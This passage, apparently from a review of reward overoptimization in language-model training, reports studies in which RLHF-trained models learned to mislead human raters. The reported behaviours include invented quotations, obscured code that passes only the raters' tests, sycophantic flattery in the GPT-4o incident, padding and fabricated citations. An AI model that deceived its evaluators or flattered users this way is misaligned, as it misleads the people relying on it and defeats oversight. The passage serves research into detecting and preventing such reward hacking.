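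Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the starting model can be no more than

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

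where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are candidates for a typical prompt. Two limits apply because a model that can't move far can't improve much, and a reward model can't guide it toward good answers that the data say nothing about. If $K$ is large and $p=1$, the limit is about $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

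They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels. They haven't yet tried the rule with human preferences.

### Averaging several reward models

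If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several should cancel some of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found strong support for this using synthetic labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. With a small drift penalty and 25% of the labels wrong, performance stayed close to its best even after 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

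The results were less hopeful with real human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each of the five language models. The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of around one percentage point or less. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. The training data did not determine how to score such answers, so the scores depended on the random seed.

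Ensembles did help. Summaries selected by a single large reward model beat the starting model's output 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models built from the same original model, and 90% for five built from separate originals. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of five built from separate originals.

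Optimizing against an ensemble of judges produced some of the same faults as optimizing against most or all of its members individually. About 50% of chat answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has less to get wrong.

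The arithmetic of averaging explains why these faults survive. If $m$ reward models each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging five models with unrelated errors cuts the variance to $0.2\sigma^2$. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance only falls to $0.84\sigma^2$, and adding more models can't bring it below $0.8\sigma^2$. Penalizing disagreement between the models doesn't help, because they agree on these answers. The human data slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and the models greatly exaggerated that preference. The human data don't explain the lists, which were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The translation ensemble probably did better because it combined metrics with very different designs.

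### Wrong answers that people accept

In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model's choice is correct by definition. They acknowledge that this leaves out mistakes in human judgments.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied those mistakes using two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed about 34 prepared tests. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, then had people judge outputs for 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The raters didn't know which outputs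 came from the trained model, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People who judged similar arguments without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
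| Programs | The two easiest prepared tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reward for programs imitated the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsense, while the trained model made up quotations with convincing statistics. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the prepared ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the prepared tests, but its error was easy to spot.

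The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. This improved correctness and misled people far less, so the likely cause is the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length carefully, so raters with more time would probably do better. The models were also small by current standards. Still, many of the votes that developers train models on come from untrained users who spend less time than these raters did.

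### A chatbot update that users liked

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The new model generally did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off,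 but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the user data were positive.

OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measurements. The user ratings rewarded the fault, which was worse than missing it. OpenAI now says it will block a release over testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. The account of the cause is preliminary, and the company published no experiment that removed only the new signal.

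These users judged what was on the screen correctly, and a person who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up can be accurately reporting that it was pleasant. Any harm comes later. OpenAI said in its first statement, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What text judges fail to register

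More recent work has found several easy ways to raise a text judge's score. A reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing until training collapsed. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), one reward counted an answer's supported claims and gave little weight to relevance, so it rose with every true but irrelevant claim added to a biography. By contrast, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward, which was also for factuality, had led to vaguer answers.

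Padding also appears where researchers can measure the damage exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) built tasks with a computable true reward and trained on deliberately weakened versions of it. With one weakened version, the training score ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test cases. They examined the flawed scorer beforehand and did a short trial run, which together let them predict which kind of exploit would appear.

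A judge that does well on planted errors may still miss real ones. During its development, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared answers from models told to make subtle factual errors with answers whose errors arose naturally. Reward models had more trouble catching the natural errors. Collections of deliberately damaged photographs have the same weakness as tests that use planted errors.

A careful reader can see all these faults in the text, but may not be able to spot a fake citation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to language models at different stages of training. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, the stage that includes learning from human preferences. Asking for sources raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in models without that training.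 A simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations favored the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven". Models that have learned to follow instructions will try to supply sources when asked, even if no reward favored fake ones. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

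### Where looking is not enough

Pictures have a big practical advantage as a test case because a viewer can see ringing, a sixth finger or a red face in a second, so researchers can quickly tell when a score is wrong. The exception was invented detail, such as the digit in the blurred house number, which a viewer can't verify by looking. Much of what matters in text has the same problem. An answer that cites a paper has the same words whether or not the paper exists, so a judge that sees only the answer must give it the same score either way, and a rater who doesn't look the paper up can't tell the difference either.

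The checks that would help differ a lot in cost:

| Property | Visible in the answer? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, flattery, needless lists | Usually | A careful reader |
| Whether a cited source exists | No | A search |
| Whether a program is correct | Partly | Thorough tests or a proof |
| Whether a program is secure | Rarely | An expert attack, which can miss holes |
| How advice turns out | No | Following people up, perhaps for years |

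When a judge with a search tool checks the sources an answer cites, it has a reference to compare them with, much like the original photograph in an image test. Advice has no such reference, because even years of follow-up can't show how the same person would have fared with different advice. Judging advice therefore requires comparing large groups of people.

More human data doesn't solve the problem if the raters share a mistake. The ensembles and scaling rules above still worked when a quarter or a third of the labels were wrong, but those errors were random and tended to cancel. Suppose each rater independently has a 41% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the rate for one question-answering model before training. A majority of 25 raters would then accept only about 18% of wrong answers. At the 65% rate measured after training, the majority would accept about 94%, so adding raters would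 make the result worse.

Stronger AI judges may do better than hurried people, but someone has to check them too. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors into scientific papers, and the best models of late 2025 identified at most 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trains against one judge, and a criterion counts as met only if three strong models from different companies all agree. This is a sensible precaution that catches faults peculiar to the training judge, though it can't catch an error that all three models would make.

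Several findings about images also hold for text, with little change. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how it behaves under optimization, as Eisenstein and colleagues showed with 25 similar reward models. Related judges tend to share mistakes, so a second judge is more useful if its design is different. Optimization also seems safer when there is plenty of room for real improvement, although for text the evidence comes mostly from the translation results.

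The repairs carry over less well, because most of them relied on people who could recognize the fault. ArtifactReward needed labels marking which pictures contained malformed objects. Retraining a judge on the latest exploits works only if someone can identify them as exploits, and early stopping requires knowing roughly when the true score peaks. Developers can identify flattery and padding, but they may miss insecure code or bad advice and so train the new judge on the same mistakes as the old one.

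A reliable check also has to measure the right thing. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on a reward model that judges images. The robots succeeded at their task more often, but one specific kind of failure became more common, and the reward model masked it. The researchers found the failure because the simulator recorded its exact state and they had counted that failure separately instead of relying on the overall success rate.
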